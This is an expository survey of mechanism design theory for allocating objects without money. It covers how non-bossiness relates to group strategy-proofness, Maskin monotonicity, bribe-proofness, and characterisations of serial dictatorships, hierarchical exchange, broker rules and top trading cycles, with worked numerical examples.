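When agents have strict rankings, the group strategy-proof rules are exactly the strategy-proof rules that are also non-bossy. Pápai proved this in 2000 for problems in which each agent receives one object, and Alva extended it in 2017 to a broad class of preferences. Root and Ahn give a direct proof for strict rankings that holds under any constraint on which allocations are feasible. Thomson credits a 1995 paper on exchange by Jackson and Barbera with first showing that strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together can protect a rule against manipulation by groups.

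One direction of the proof is short. A group strategy-proof rule is strategy-proof because a single agent counts as a group. To show it is also non-bossy, suppose agent i can change agent j's object, but not its own, by changing its report. Agent j strictly prefers one of its two objects. If j prefers the new one, i and j can manipulate the rule at the original profile, with i submitting the new report. If j prefers the old one, they can manipulate the rule at the profile where i's new report is the truth, with i submitting the old report. Either way, the rule is not group strategy-proof.

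The other direction uses agent i's menu, the set of objects it could obtain by changing its own report while the other reports stay fixed. A strategy-proof rule must give agent i the object on this menu that its report ranks highest. Otherwise, an agent whose true ranking matches that report could gain by submitting a different report that leads to that object.

Now let the rule be strategy-proof and non-bossy, and let R be the true profile. Suppose that the members of a group S misreport, producing the profile R′, and that no member loses. Let $t_i$ be the object member i gets at R and $c_i$ the object it gets at R′. We can show that the whole allocation is the same at both profiles, so no member gains.

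For each member, let $R^*_i$ be a third ranking, formed by moving $c_i$ to the top of its true ranking. Starting from R, suppose the members switch to these rankings one at a time.

- The first member to switch holds $t_i$, its favourite on the menu, and only $c_i$ has risen in its ranking.
- If $c_i$ is the same object as $t_i$, it remains the favourite. If it is a different object, the member truly prefers it to $t_i$, since it does not lose from the collusion. In that case $c_i$ cannot be on the menu, or the member would already have received it.
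- So the member keeps $t_i$, and by non-bossiness everybody else's object also stays the same. The next member is then in the same position, and after all the switches the allocation is still $f(R)$.

Now start from R′ and let the members switch to the same rankings one at a time. Each member holds $c_i$, so $c_i$ is on its menu. Its new ranking puts $c_i$ first, so it keeps $c_i$, and by non-bossiness nothing else changes. After all the switches, the allocation is still $f(R')$. Both sequences end at the same profile, because the agents outside S report truthfully throughout. Therefore $f(R) = f(R')$.

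The second-choice rule shows where the proof needs non-bossiness. Agent 1 gets a with or without the collusion and truly ranks a first, so $R^*_1$ is its true ranking. When agent 1 switches from the false report a, b, x to this ranking, it keeps a, but x moves from agent 3 back to agent 2.

The theorem also shows that if a group of any size can manipulate a rule, one or two agents can too. Such a rule either fails strategy-proofness or is bossy. At some profile, though perhaps not the one where the group manipulates, either an agent gains by lying alone or one agent's lie helps another at no cost to the liar. Root and Ahn use this to simplify the study of complicated rules. They hold all but two agents' reports fixed and study the rule that remains for those two. The full rule is group strategy-proof if and only if every such two-agent rule is.

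A group strategy-proof rule is also efficient among the allocations that it ever chooses. Otherwise, at some true profile, the agents could together submit a different profile and get an allocation that is better for some of them and worse for none, which contradicts group strategy-proofness. If the rule chooses each feasible allocation at some profile or other, it is efficient among all feasible allocations. The rule that always gives a to agent 1, x to agent 2 and b to agent 3 is group strategy-proof but inefficient, because it chooses the same allocation at every profile.

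When all agents share one outcome, as with the hospital site, every rule is non-bossy. Strategy-proofness then implies group strategy-proofness if preferences are strict.

### Maskin monotonicity

In this setting, group strategy-proofness is also equivalent to Maskin monotonicity. A rule is Maskin monotonic if it still chooses the same allocation whenever the agents' rankings change without any object moving from below an agent's allotment to above it.

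For example, in the profile at the start of this section, agent 1 gets a, agent 2 gets x and agent 3 gets b. Agents 1 and 2 get their favourites, so each can rearrange its other two objects. Agent 3 ranks only a below b, so it can adopt any of the three rankings that keep a below b. A Maskin monotonic rule must choose the same allocation at all 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 resulting profiles. The serial dictatorship with the order 1, 2, 3 does so, but the second-choice rule changes the allocation when agent 1 switches from a, x, b to a, b, x.

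The proof of the equivalence uses the same steps as before. When agents' rankings change one at a time under a strategy-proof and non-bossy rule, and nothing overtakes an agent's allotment in its ranking, that allotment remains its favourite on the menu. Non-bossiness then keeps the other agents' allotments the same, so the rule is Maskin monotonic.

Conversely, suppose a rule is Maskin monotonic. When the rankings change from R to the $R^*_i$ above, only $c_i$ rises, and it was already above $t_i$ or identical to it, so nothing overtakes $t_i$. When they change from R′ to the $R^*_i$, $c_i$ rises to the top, so nothing can overtake it. Maskin monotonicity requires that neither change alters the allocation, so the group gains nothing. Pycia and Ünver (2021) prove the three-way equivalence for voting as well as allocation, in settings with discrete alternatives and a rich enough set of possible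 preferences.

The condition comes from Maskin's work on Nash implementation, in which a designer looks for a game whose equilibria, at every preference profile, lead to the allocation that the rule prescribes. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can get something it prefers by changing only its own action. Suppose an allocation is an equilibrium outcome, and preferences then change without any object rising above an agent's allotment in that agent's ranking. No agent gains a reason to deviate, so the allocation is still an equilibrium outcome and the rule must still choose it. Maskin monotonicity is therefore necessary for Nash implementation, and when agents have strict rankings over objects, no designer can implement a bossy rule this way.

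Thomson doubts that this gives non-bossiness much value of its own. He knows of no weaker form of implementation that is possible for rules that are non-bossy but not Maskin monotonic.

### When agents are indifferent

The equivalence theorem relies on strict preferences and fails in both directions when some houses are identical. In *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses*, Klaus shows this with two rules for three agents. Agents 1 and 2 own houses a1 and a2, both of type a, and agent 3 owns a house of type b. Each agent reports which type it prefers.

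One is the bossy rule described earlier, in which agent 3's report decides whether agents 1 and 2 exchange their identical houses. No report affects anyone's welfare, so no group can gain, and the rule is group strategy-proof.

Klaus's other rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy but not group strategy-proof.

| Types reported by agents 1, 2, 3 | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
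| b, a, a | b | a2 | a1 |
| b, b, a | a2 | b | a1 |
| any others | a1 | a2 | b |

Suppose agent 1 prefers type a, agent 2 prefers type b and agent 3 prefers type a. If all are truthful, everyone keeps their own house, and agents 2 and 3 are dissatisfied. If agent 1 reports b instead, it moves from a1 to a2, which is just as good, and the other two get the types they want. The rule is non-bossy only because agent 1 changes houses. No agent ever ends up worse off than in its own house, so requiring voluntary participation would not exclude the rule.

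Klaus proves that the equivalence theorem holds again with identical houses if welfare non-bossiness replaces non-bossiness. As above, the proof lets the colluders switch one at a time from both profiles, but it tracks the type of house each agent gets rather than the house itself. All agents agree on which houses are identical, so an agent who is indifferent between two houses under its old report is also indifferent under its new one. This avoids the ambiguity that usually affects welfare versions of non-bossiness.

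### When agents divide several goods

There are obstacles besides indifference. The uniform rule gives every agent its ideal amount of a good, subject to a common limit. In *A Characterization of the Uniform Rule with Several Commodities and Agents*, Morimoto, Serizawa and Ching (2010) apply the rule to each of several goods separately. They assume that preferences are separable, meaning an agent's preferences over amounts of one good do not depend on how much it has of the others.

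The resulting rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy. It is non-bossy because an agent whose bundle stays the same after a new report also gets the same amount of each good, and the one-good rule then leaves the other agents' amounts unchanged. But two agents can still gain by lying together.

Suppose two agents share 10 kg of rice and 10 kg of beans, and each wants all of both. Agent 1 cares more about rice, and its dissatisfaction when it gets x kg of rice and y kg of beans is $4(10-x)^2 + (10-y)^2$. Agent 2 cares more about beans, and its dissatisfaction is $(10-x)^2 + 4(10-y)^2$.

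| | Agent 1 gets (rice, beans) | Agent 2 gets (rice, beans) | Dissatisfaction of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are truthful | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 125 |
| They report ideals of (8, 2) and (2, 8) | (8, 2) | (2, 8) | 80 |

The false ideals add up to exactly 10 kg of each good, so the rule gives both agents what they ask for. Both gain, so the rule is not even weakly group strategy-proof. Requiring non-bossiness would not have prevented this, since every rule that divides a fixed total between two agents is non-bossy.

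The proof of the equivalence theorem does not work here because the set of possible preferences is too small. The proof requires a preference under which agent 1 ranks the collusive bundle (8, 2) first but still chooses (5, 5) from its menu when agent 2 is truthful. That menu contains every bundle with at most 5 kg of each good. An agent with separable preferences that ranks (8, 2) first would choose (5, 2) from this menu, because its ideal amount of beans is 2 kg.

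Morimoto and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that is strategy-proof, non-bossy, symmetric and unanimous. Symmetry requires that agents with the same preferences get bundles they like equally well, and unanimity now applies when the ideals add up to the total amount of each good. The collusion also works with more than two agents, for example if the others want none of either good. So no rule with these four properties is group strategy-proof.

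Thomson reports that strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together imply group strategy-proofness for classical divisible goods and for several models in which agents receive sets of objects. The implication fails when agents who each own several objects exchange them, and when each agent must receive one object of every type, such as one house and one car. Small changes in a model can determine whether the implication holds, and when Thomson wrote in 2014, no theorem gave general conditions for it.

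### Bribes

Agent 1 has no motive of its own to help agent 3 under the second-choice rule, but a payment could provide one. Once agents can pay each other, an agent may even tell a lie that gives it a worse outcome, if the payment more than covers its loss.

Suppose agent 1 alone decides where a city builds a hospital, and the rule itself requires no payments. A northern site is worth $1 more to agent 1 than a southern one, while the southern site is worth $10 more to agent 2. This rule is strategy-proof, non-bossy and group strategy-proof. But agent 2 can pay agent 1 $5 to choose the southern site, which leaves agent 1 $4 better off and agent 2 $5 better off.

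*Manipulation through Bribes* (Schummer, 2000) studies rules that choose an outcome and a payment for each agent. An agent's payoff is the value of the outcome to it plus the money it receives. A rule is bribe-proof if it is strategy-proof and no agent can pay another to misreport so that both gain. Equivalently, no agent can raise its own payoff, or its combined payoff with one other agent, by lying. If a lie raises the combined payoff, some bribe divides the gain so that both agents benefit.

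In this model, every bribe-proof rule is non-bossy. If agent i's report could change agent j's payment without changing i's own payment or the outcome, j could offer i a small part of the difference to submit the report j prefers. The hospital example shows that a non-bossy rule is not always bribe-proof.

Schummer's main results show how much stronger bribe-proofness is. If there are finitely many outcomes and an agent's valuation can change gradually from any possible one to any other, then under a bribe-proof rule no agent's payoff depends on another agent's report.

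To see why, let agent i's valuation change gradually until the rule switches from one outcome to another. Strategy-proofness implies that i is indifferent between the two outcomes at that point, payments included, since otherwise it would gain by lying at a nearby valuation. If agent j preferred one side of the switch, a tiny bribe would persuade i to report a valuation on that side when its true valuation was just on the other. So j's payoff must not change at the switch either.

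Rules of this kind can still respond to reports. Schummer gives an example with two agents in neighbouring offices, each with its own air conditioner. Agent 1's machine is noisy and reduces agent 2's comfort by one unit when it runs. The rule lets agent 2 control its own machine, and lets agent 1 run the noisy one if it pays agent 2 exactly one unit. Agent 1's choice changes the outcome but never agent 2's payoff, so agent 2 has no reason to offer a bribe.

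Even this flexibility disappears if, for every outcome and every possible valuation, the agent could also have a valuation under which that outcome is worth more relative to all the others. Schummer proves that a bribe-proof rule must then choose the same outcome and payments at every profile. In *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions*, Mizukami (2003) reaches the same conclusion with a weaker version of this condition and without the assumption about gradual changes. Bribe-proofness in such settings therefore excludes even dictatorial rules, which non-bossiness and strategy-proofness allow.

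The exceptions depend on fine details. Suppose agents choose a point on a line, and each loses one unit of money for every unit of distance from its ideal point. A rule that chooses the median ideal point and makes no payments is then bribe-proof. If the ideal points are 2, 5 and 9, the rule chooses 5. Moving the choice to 6 would cost the median agent 1 and benefit the agent at 9 by 1, so no bribe could make both better off.

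But if only whole numbers are possible, a median agent whose ideal is 1.51 gets 2 and would lose just 0.02 if the choice moved to 1. An agent whose ideal is 1 would pay the median agent more than 0.02 for that change. Bribery also becomes possible if agents care about distance to different degrees, since the median agent may care less than the others.

Bribe-proofness still does not rule out every form of collusion, because it covers only bribes in which one of the two agents lies. Schummer constructs a bribe-proof rule that a pair can manipulate by lying together. It has two agents, each with only two possible valuations. At one profile, both get a payoff of 0 if they are truthful. If only one lies, the liar loses 10 and the other gains 2, so no bribe is worthwhile. If both lie, each gains 1.

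Schummer's results also assume that the two agents know each other's valuations and trust each other to keep the bargain. Without that knowledge, the gains from bribery are harder to realise. If the pair agrees in advance that agent i will receive a bribe whenever its valuation calls for one, i can pretend to have such a valuation and collect money for a report it would have made anyway. Schummer discusses Crémer (1996), who found that, for choices between two outcomes, there are strategy-proof rules that no pair can exploit through an agreement that is itself strategy-proof. This protection does not extend to auctions in general. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions* shows that very simple bribes can disrupt any efficient and strategy-proof auction, even if the bidders do not know each other's valuations.

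### Bossiness when agents take turns

*Equilibria of Round-Robin* (Goldberg, Hollender and Tyrovolas, 2026) finds a similar problem when agents choose objects themselves, as sports teams do in a player draft, instead of submitting reports to a rule. In round-robin picking, agents take one object at a time in a fixed order, which repeats until no objects remain. Everyone sees the earlier picks.

Agents can gain by not taking their favourite item first. Suppose agent A values items x, y and z at 3, 2 and 1, agent B values them at 1, 3 and 2, and they pick in the order A, B, A. If both always take their favourite remaining item, A gets x and z, worth 4 to A. But if A takes y first, B takes z, and A still gets x, for a total of 5.

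Goldberg and colleagues therefore look at subgame perfect equilibria, in which every agent's plan is a best response to the others' plans from any point in the game onwards. They call a game bossy at equilibrium if one agent can switch between two equilibrium plans, with the others' plans fixed, and change another agent's payoff but not its own. In their example, agents A, B and C pick in that order from six items.

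| | u | v | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Value to B | 16 | 32 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Value to C | 8 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 16 | 1 |

The value of a set is the sum of the values of its items. Since the item values are all powers of two, no agent is indifferent between two different sets. A computer search of the game found exactly two equilibrium allocations.

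| A's first pick | Order of picks | A's items (value) | B's items (value) | C's items (value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | u, v, x, w, y, z | u, w (40) | v, y (34) | x, z (33) |
| w | w, x, y, u, v, z | u, w (40) | v, x (40) | y, z (17) |

If A takes u first, the best remaining item for both A and B is v. B must take it at once or lose it, which leaves x for C. If A takes w first, its next pick will be u, so B can take x first and v later, and C gets y. A ends up with u and w either way, but its first pick decides whether C gets 33 or 17.

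Goldberg and colleagues note that C would have good reason to pay A to start with u. If the values were sums of money, C could offer up to 16, while B would pay no more than 6 for the other order. The researchers also combine k copies of the example, with the values in each copy much larger than those in the one before, to get games with three agents, 6k items and at least $2^k$ equilibrium allocations, which means at least 1,024 with 60 items.

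## Assigning one indivisible object to each agent

The effect of excluding bossy rules is best understood when each agent receives one indivisible object and nobody pays. Many rules for this problem are efficient and strategy-proof. Those that are also non-bossy all work by giving agents control over objects and letting them trade. Further requirements narrow this family to the serial dictatorships.

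### One object for several agents

The simplest case has only one object. *Dominant Strategy Implementation on Private Goods Domains with Indivisibilities* (Pápai, 1996) assumes that each agent either wants the object or would rather not have it, and that the object may go to nobody. A strategy-proof rule can use only whether each agent wants the object. If it also mattered how strongly an agent wanted it, an agent could gain by reporting whichever strength wins the object.

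An efficient rule gives the object to somebody who wants it whenever anybody does. Such a rule is strategy-proof if it uses only the yes-or-no answers, because an agent who wants the object can only misreport by answering "no", and then gets nothing. With three agents, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 of these rules, because a rule must pick one of three agents when all of them want the object, and one of two agents in each of the three cases where exactly two want it.

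Pápai's example of a bossy rule is one of the 24. The agents have a fixed order 1, 2, 3. If an odd number of them want the object, the first of these in the order gets it, and if an even number want it, the second does. When all three want the object, agent 1 gets it. If agent 2 instead says "no", only two agents want the object, and agent 3 gets it. Agent 2 gets nothing in either case, so agent 2 is a boss.

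Only serial dictatorships are efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy here. Suppose agent 1 gets the object when everybody wants it. As in the argument for divisible goods, the other agents can change their answers one at a time without affecting the outcome, so agent 1 gets the object whenever it wants it. The same argument, applied to the profiles where agent 1 does not want the object, identifies the next agent in the order, and so on. Of the 24 efficient and strategy-proof rules for three agents, six are non-bossy, one for each order.

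Pápai shows that the result still holds if efficiency is replaced with the weaker requirement that each possible outcome occur at some profile. She compares it to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategy-proof voting rule that can choose any of three or more options must have a dictator. The odd-even rule shows that this conclusion can fail for bossy rules.

### Neutrality and the serial dictatorships

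Suppose again that each agent receives its own object. Svensson's theorem states that the strategy-proof, non-bossy and neutral rules are exactly the serial dictatorships. Feng and Coreno outline the proof, which first determines the order of the agents at simple profiles and then extends this order to all other profiles.

Suppose there are as many objects as agents, and let f be a rule with the three properties. Take one profile where all agents report the same ranking, and number the agents so that agent 1 gets the first object in that ranking, agent 2 the second, and so on. Any other common ranking is a renaming of the objects, so by neutrality agent k gets the kth object in every common ranking.

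Take any profile R and run the serial dictatorship with the order 1, 2, …, n. Let $o_k$ be the object that agent k picks. If everybody reported the ranking $o_1, o_2, \dots, o_n$, f would choose the same allocation, because f would give agent k the kth object in that ranking.

Suppose the agents switch from this common ranking to their rankings in R. Agent k picked $o_k$ when $o_{k+1}, \dots, o_n$ were still available, so in R it can prefer only $o_1, \dots, o_{k-1}$ to $o_k$. These objects were already above $o_k$ in the common ranking, so no object moves from below $o_k$ to above it. Strategy-proof and non-bossy rules are Maskin monotonic, as the previous section explained, so f chooses the same allocation at R.

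If there are more objects than agents, the proof must also show that when all n agents rank the objects the same way, they get the top n. This follows from efficiency. Renaming the objects can turn any allocation into any other, so a neutral rule chooses every allocation at some profile. A group strategy-proof rule that does so is efficient.

The proof uses neutrality only to compare profiles at which all agents report the same ranking. Feng and Coreno credit Sen and Singh (2026) with a version of the theorem that assumes only this weaker form of neutrality and non-wastefulness.

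The theorem is false without non-bossiness. Suppose four agents rank objects a, b, c and d. Agent 1 picks first and agent 2 second. If agent 2 takes the object that agent 1 ranks second, agent 3 picks next and agent 4 last. Otherwise, agent 4 picks before agent 3.

This rule has all the other properties:

- It is neutral because it never refers to an object by name. Renaming the objects changes agent 1's second choice and agent 2's pick in the same way, so the order of the agents stays the same.
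- It is strategy-proof because agents 1 and 2 always get their favourites among the objects available when they pick. Agents 3 and 4 cannot affect which of them goes first, and each gets its favourite of what is left.
- It is efficient because the outcome is always that of a serial dictatorship with the order 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 4, 3.

To see that it is bossy, suppose every agent reports the ranking a, b, c, d. Agent 2 takes b, which is agent 1's second choice, so agents 1 to 4 get a, b, c and d respectively. If agent 1 instead reports a, c, b, d, agents 1 and 2 still get a and b. But b is no longer agent 1's second choice, so agent 4 gets c and agent 3 gets d.

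The rule also shows where the proof needs non-bossiness. When all agents rank the objects the same way, agent 2 takes agent 1's second choice, so the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, as in a serial dictatorship. The order changes only when agent 1 departs from the common ranking.

In a similar rule for three agents, agent 1 takes its favourite object, agent 2 receives agent 1's second choice, and agent 3 receives agent 1's third choice. Agents 2 and 3 then swap if both want to. The rule is neutral, strategy-proof and efficient, but agent 1 decides what the other two start with.

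### Ties and the sequential dictatorships

Neutrality prevents a rule from treating some objects differently from others. Feng and Coreno replace it with pairwise tie-breaking, a condition on how a rule treats agents. When two agents report the same ranking, one of them gets an object that both rank above the other's. Pairwise tie-breaking requires that, if the other agents' reports stay fixed, this is the same agent whatever ranking the two share.

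Feng and Coreno prove that a rule is non-wasteful, strategy-proof and non-bossy and satisfies pairwise tie-breaking if and only if it is a sequential dictatorship, in which the next agent to choose may depend on what earlier agents took. These four properties together imply efficiency.

The first step is to show that no two agents would both gain from a swap. Suppose agent 1 holds x, agent 2 holds y, and each prefers the other's object. If agent 1 now ranks y first and x second, and agent 2 ranks x first and y second, no object moves from below an agent's own object to above it. By Maskin monotonicity, the allocation stays the same.

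The allocation also stays the same if agent 1 moves x to the top and ranks the other objects as agent 2 does. Both agents then prefer x to y, and agent 1 does better. If instead agent 2 moves y to the top and ranks the other objects as agent 1 does, both prefer y to x, and agent 2 does better. Which agent does better therefore depends on the ranking they share, which violates pairwise tie-breaking.

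The next step finds the agent who chooses first. Suppose everyone reports the same ranking and there are no spare objects. The agent with the last object in the ranking cannot get a different one by changing its report, since any other object would be an improvement. By non-bossiness, its report has no effect on the allocation. Feng and Coreno then let the other agents' reports vary too, one agent at a time from the bottom of the ranking up. They show that the agent with the best object keeps it throughout, so that agent gets the object whenever it reports this ranking, whatever the others report.

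The same agent must have this privilege for every ranking. If agent 1 had it for one ranking and agent 2 for another, agent 1 would do better when both reported the first ranking and agent 2 when both reported the second, which would again violate pairwise tie-breaking. Similar reasoning shows which agent chooses next after each possible pick.

This theorem fails without non-bossiness. Under the second-choice rule, agent 1's second choice decides whether agent 2 or agent 3 picks next. This rule satisfies all the other conditions but not the theorem's conclusion.

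Feng and Coreno require that each agent do at least as well as it would if all the others shared its ranking. When this condition replaces non-bossiness alongside non-wastefulness, strategy-proofness and pairwise tie-breaking, only the serial dictatorships remain, a smaller family than non-bossiness allows.

For example, suppose agent 1 chooses first, and agent 2 chooses second if agent 1 takes a and last otherwise. If everybody ranks a, b, c, agent 2 gets b. But if agent 1 takes b, agent 3 chooses second and takes a, so agent 2 gets c. This sequential dictatorship therefore violates the new condition.

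This replacement fails if agents may receive nothing. In Feng and Coreno's example, agent 1 again chooses first and may decline every object. If it declines them all and ranks b above a, agent 3 chooses before agent 2. Otherwise, agent 2 chooses before agent 3. The rule satisfies the new condition and all the others, including the requirement that nobody receives an unwanted object. But when agent 1 wants nothing, its ranking of two objects it would refuse can change what the others receive.

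One can also obtain the sequential dictatorships by strengthening non-bossiness to the rectangular property. Suppose several agents change their reports, and each change, made alone, would leave that agent's object the same. The rectangular property requires that the whole allocation stay the same when they all change their reports together. Non-bossiness is the special case in which only one agent changes its report.

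According to Feng and Coreno, Fujinaka and Wakayama showed in 2011 that, with equal numbers of agents and objects, the sequential dictatorships are the only efficient and strategy-proof rules with this property. The property excludes rules under which two agents each own one object and swap if both want to. If both prefer their own object, neither can cause a swap by changing only its own report, but they can cause one if both change their reports.

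### Ownership, inheritance and trade

Without pairwise tie-breaking, different agents can have priority for different objects. *Strategyproof Assignment by Hierarchical Exchange* (Pápai, 2000) describes such rules. They treat agents as if they owned objects, although nobody owns anything before the rule is applied.

Each object starts with an owner, and one agent may own several. Every agent points to the owner of its favourite object. There is always at least one cycle, in which agents point to each other in turn or a single agent points to itself. The agents in a cycle take their favourites and leave. The remaining agents inherit any other objects those agents owned, and the process repeats.

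Suppose agent 1 owns a and b, agent 2 owns c, agent 3 owns d, and agent 4 inherits whatever agent 1 leaves behind.

| Agent | Owns at the start | Ranking | Gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | c, a, b, d | c |
| 2 | c | a, b, c, d | a |
| 3 | d | b, d, a, c | b |
| 4 | nothing | c, d, b, a | d |

In the first round, agents 1 and 2 point to each other, so they trade a for c and leave. Agent 4 inherits b. In the second round, c is gone. Agent 3 wants b and agent 4 wants d, so they also trade.

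The heir to an object may depend on who has left and with which objects, but not on anything else in the reported rankings. This makes the rule non-bossy. If an agent gets the same object under two reports, the same trades take place, though perhaps in different rounds, and the remaining objects pass to the same heirs. If the heir to b depended on how agent 1 ranked the objects it did not get, agent 1 could change other agents' assignments without changing its own.

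An agent must also keep what it owns until either it or the object leaves. Otherwise an agent may gain by lying, as in this example from a supplement by Pycia and Ünver (2017). Suppose agent 1 owns a and agent 2 owns b and c, but the rule transfers b and c to agent 3 once agent 1 has left with a. All three agents prefer a to b and b to c. If they are truthful, agent 1 takes a, agent 3 takes b, and agent 2 gets c. But agent 2 can get b by claiming that b is its favourite, because it then takes b in the first round.

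In a sequential dictatorship, a single agent always owns everything that remains. In the example with four agents, ownership is divided, and pairwise tie-breaking fails. Suppose agent 1 ranks a first and agent 4 ranks b first. If agents 2 and 3 both report the ranking c, d, a, b, agent 2 keeps c and does better than agent 3. If they both report d, c, a, b, agent 3 keeps d and does better than agent 2.

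Pápai shows that the hierarchical exchange rules are exactly the group strategy-proof and efficient rules that are also "reallocation-proof". A rule is reallocation-proof if no two agents can lie about their preferences and then swap the objects they receive so that one gains and the other is not hurt. This condition applies only when neither agent would change their own object by lying alone.

The condition that each lie alone leaves the liar's object unchanged matters, because even serial dictatorships allow plans of this kind that violate it. Suppose agents choose in the order 1, 2, 3. Agent 1 ranks the objects a, b, c, and agents 2 and 3 rank them b, c, a. If all are truthful, agents 1, 2 and 3 get a, b and c, respectively. If agent 1 takes b instead, agent 2 takes c and agent 3 gets a. Agents 1 and 3 then swap, so agent 1 has a again and agent 3 has b instead of c. Reallocation-proofness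 does not rule this out, because agent 1's lie alone changes its object.

Velez (2014) characterises the efficient, consistent and strategy-proof rules, which form a smaller family within hierarchical exchange and all work through inheritance and trade. He does not need to assume non-bossiness because consistent rules are always non-bossy. If there are at least four objects, it is enough to require efficiency in two-agent problems and consistency when all but two agents leave.

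### Brokers

Some efficient and group strategy-proof rules are not hierarchical exchange rules. Pycia and Ünver (2017), in *Incentive compatible allocation and exchange of discrete resources*, cover the rest by adding brokers, agents who can trade the object they control for another one but cannot take it while other agents remain.

Suppose agent 1 is the broker of a, agent 2 owns b, and agent 3 owns c. Agents 2 and 3 both rank a, b, c. Agent 1 also ranks a first but cannot take it, so it points to the owner of its second choice.

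| Agent 1 reports | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | b | a | c |
| a, c, b | c | b | a |

Agent 1's second choice decides which of the other two agents does better, as in the second-choice rule. But here agent 1's own object also changes, so the rule is not bossy. Hierarchical exchange cannot produce this pattern, because the owner of object a would get a in both cases.

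The outcome is efficient even though the broker does not get its favourite object. Agent 1 loses object a only to an agent who ranks it first, so giving a to agent 1 would hurt that agent. If agents 2 and 3 prefer to keep b and c, agent 1 gets a.

Pycia and Ünver call the resulting family "trading cycles" and prove that it consists of exactly the efficient and group strategy-proof rules. The main step is to show that any such rule gives each object either an owner or a broker. The owner gets the object whenever they rank it first. An object without an owner has a single broker, who gets their second choice whenever everybody ranks that object first. The same is true of the remaining objects after some agents have left.

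A broker controls only one object, and there is at most one broker at a time, except that when three objects remain, each may have its own broker. Neutrality excludes brokers and divided ownership, so Svensson's theorem follows from this result.

Non-bossiness also accounts for some of the restrictions on what happens when a broker loses its role. In an example from Pycia and Ünver's supplement, agent 1 owns a and d, agent 2 is the broker of b, and agent 3 owns c. If agent 1 leaves with a, agent 3 becomes the owner of b, and if agent 3 then leaves with b, agent 4 inherits c. Agent 1 likes a best, and agents 2 and 4 like c best.

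If agent 3 ranks b first, it trades c for b with agent 2 in the first round, and agent 4 gets d. If agent 3 ranks a first and b second, it waits while agent 1 takes a. Agent 3 then owns b and takes it, agent 4 inherits c, and agent 2 gets d. Agent 3 gets b in both cases, but its report determines whether agent 2 or agent 4 gets c. The rule avoids this problem if agent 2, the former broker, inherits c instead.

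Reallocation-proofness excludes brokers. In the three-agent example, suppose the true rankings are a, c, b for agent 1; b, a, c for agent 2; and a, b, c for agent 3. If everyone is truthful, agent 2 keeps b, and agents 1 and 3 trade, so agent 1 gets c and agent 3 gets a. If agents 1 and 2 both report a, b, c, they trade with each other, and agent 1 gets b while agent 2 gets a. They can then swap, which leaves agent 2 with b as before and gives agent 1 its favourite, a. Neither lie would have changed the liar's own object if the other agent had been truthful.

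Whether this is a reason to avoid brokers depends on whether agents can swap objects afterwards. Pycia and Ünver note that students may be unable to exchange dormitory rooms without the school's approval. They also give an example in which a rule with one broker distributes objects more equally than any hierarchical exchange rule.

### How many rules are bossy

A case with three agents and three objects shows how many rules non-bossiness removes. Some efficient and strategy-proof rules always give agent 1 its favourite, leaving agents 2 and 3 to share the other two objects. If they prefer different objects, efficiency requires that each get the one it prefers. If they prefer the same object, the rule must choose a winner. They might both prefer either object, and either agent could win it, so there are four ways to settle these conflicts.

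| Requirements | What can affect how agents 2 and 3 share | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient and strategy-proof | agent 1's whole ranking | 4⁶ = 4,096 |
| Also non-bossy | agent 1's favourite | 4³ = 64 |
| Also pairwise tie-breaking | agent 1's favourite, with the same winner for both objects | 2³ = 8 |
| Also neutral | nothing | 2 |

Non-bossiness therefore excludes 4,032 of the 4,096 rules. The 64 that remain are hierarchical exchange rules in which agent 1 owns every object at first. Eight of them are sequential dictatorships, including two serial dictatorships.

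No general description of the efficient and strategy-proof rules seems to exist when bossy ones are allowed, but some theorems describe parts of this family without assuming non-bossiness. Feng and Coreno report that Hashimoto (2018) described the efficient and strategy-proof rules under which each agent does at least as well as if all the others shared its ranking. In his model, agents may remain unassigned, and the rules work by trade with a particular kind of inheritance.

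Pycia and Ünver (2022), in *Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design*, consider rules that always choose the best allocation according to some social ranking. This ranking may depend on the agents' reports but must satisfy two conditions introduced by Kenneth Arrow. First, if one allocation is better than another for some agents and worse for none, it must rank higher. Second, the order of two allocations may depend only on how the agents compare those two.

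If the ranking must also compare every pair of allocations, the only strategy-proof rules of this kind are what Pycia and Ünver call "almost sequential dictatorships". These work like sequential dictatorships, except that when only two agents and two objects remain, each agent may own one of the objects. All 64 non-bossy rules in the table are almost sequential dictatorships.

Bossy rules cannot satisfy even a weaker version of the requirement, in which the social ranking only has to place the chosen allocation above all others. Pycia and Ünver show that an efficient rule meets this version if and only if it is "auditable", meaning that one can refute any false claim about which allocation the rule chose by asking each agent to compare the claimed allocation with the actual one.

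Suppose that, under the second-choice rule, agent 1 reports a, x, b, and agents 2 and 3 report x, b, a. The rule gives a to agent 1, x to agent 2 and b to agent 3. Somebody claims instead that agent 2 gets b and agent 3 gets x. Agent 1 gets a in both allocations, agent 2 prefers the correct one, and agent 3 prefers the claimed one. These comparisons cannot refute the claim, because they would be the same if agent 1 had reported a, b, x, in which case the claim would be true. The same problem arises for any bossy rule, because a boss can change the allocation without changing how any agent compares the old allocation with the new one.

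### When agents already own houses

In a housing market, each agent starts with its own house and may exchange it for another. The top trading cycles rule is the hierarchical exchange rule that uses this initial ownership. Each agent points to the owner of its favourite remaining house, and the agents in each cycle trade and leave. Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published the rule in 1974 and attributed it to David Gale.

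Ma proved in 1994 that, in a housing market with strict preferences, top trading cycles is the only rule that is efficient, strategy-proof and voluntary, meaning that nobody receives a house they like less than their own. The theorem does not assume non-bossiness, but top trading cycles is non-bossy, so every bossy rule in this setting is inefficient, open to manipulation or involuntary.

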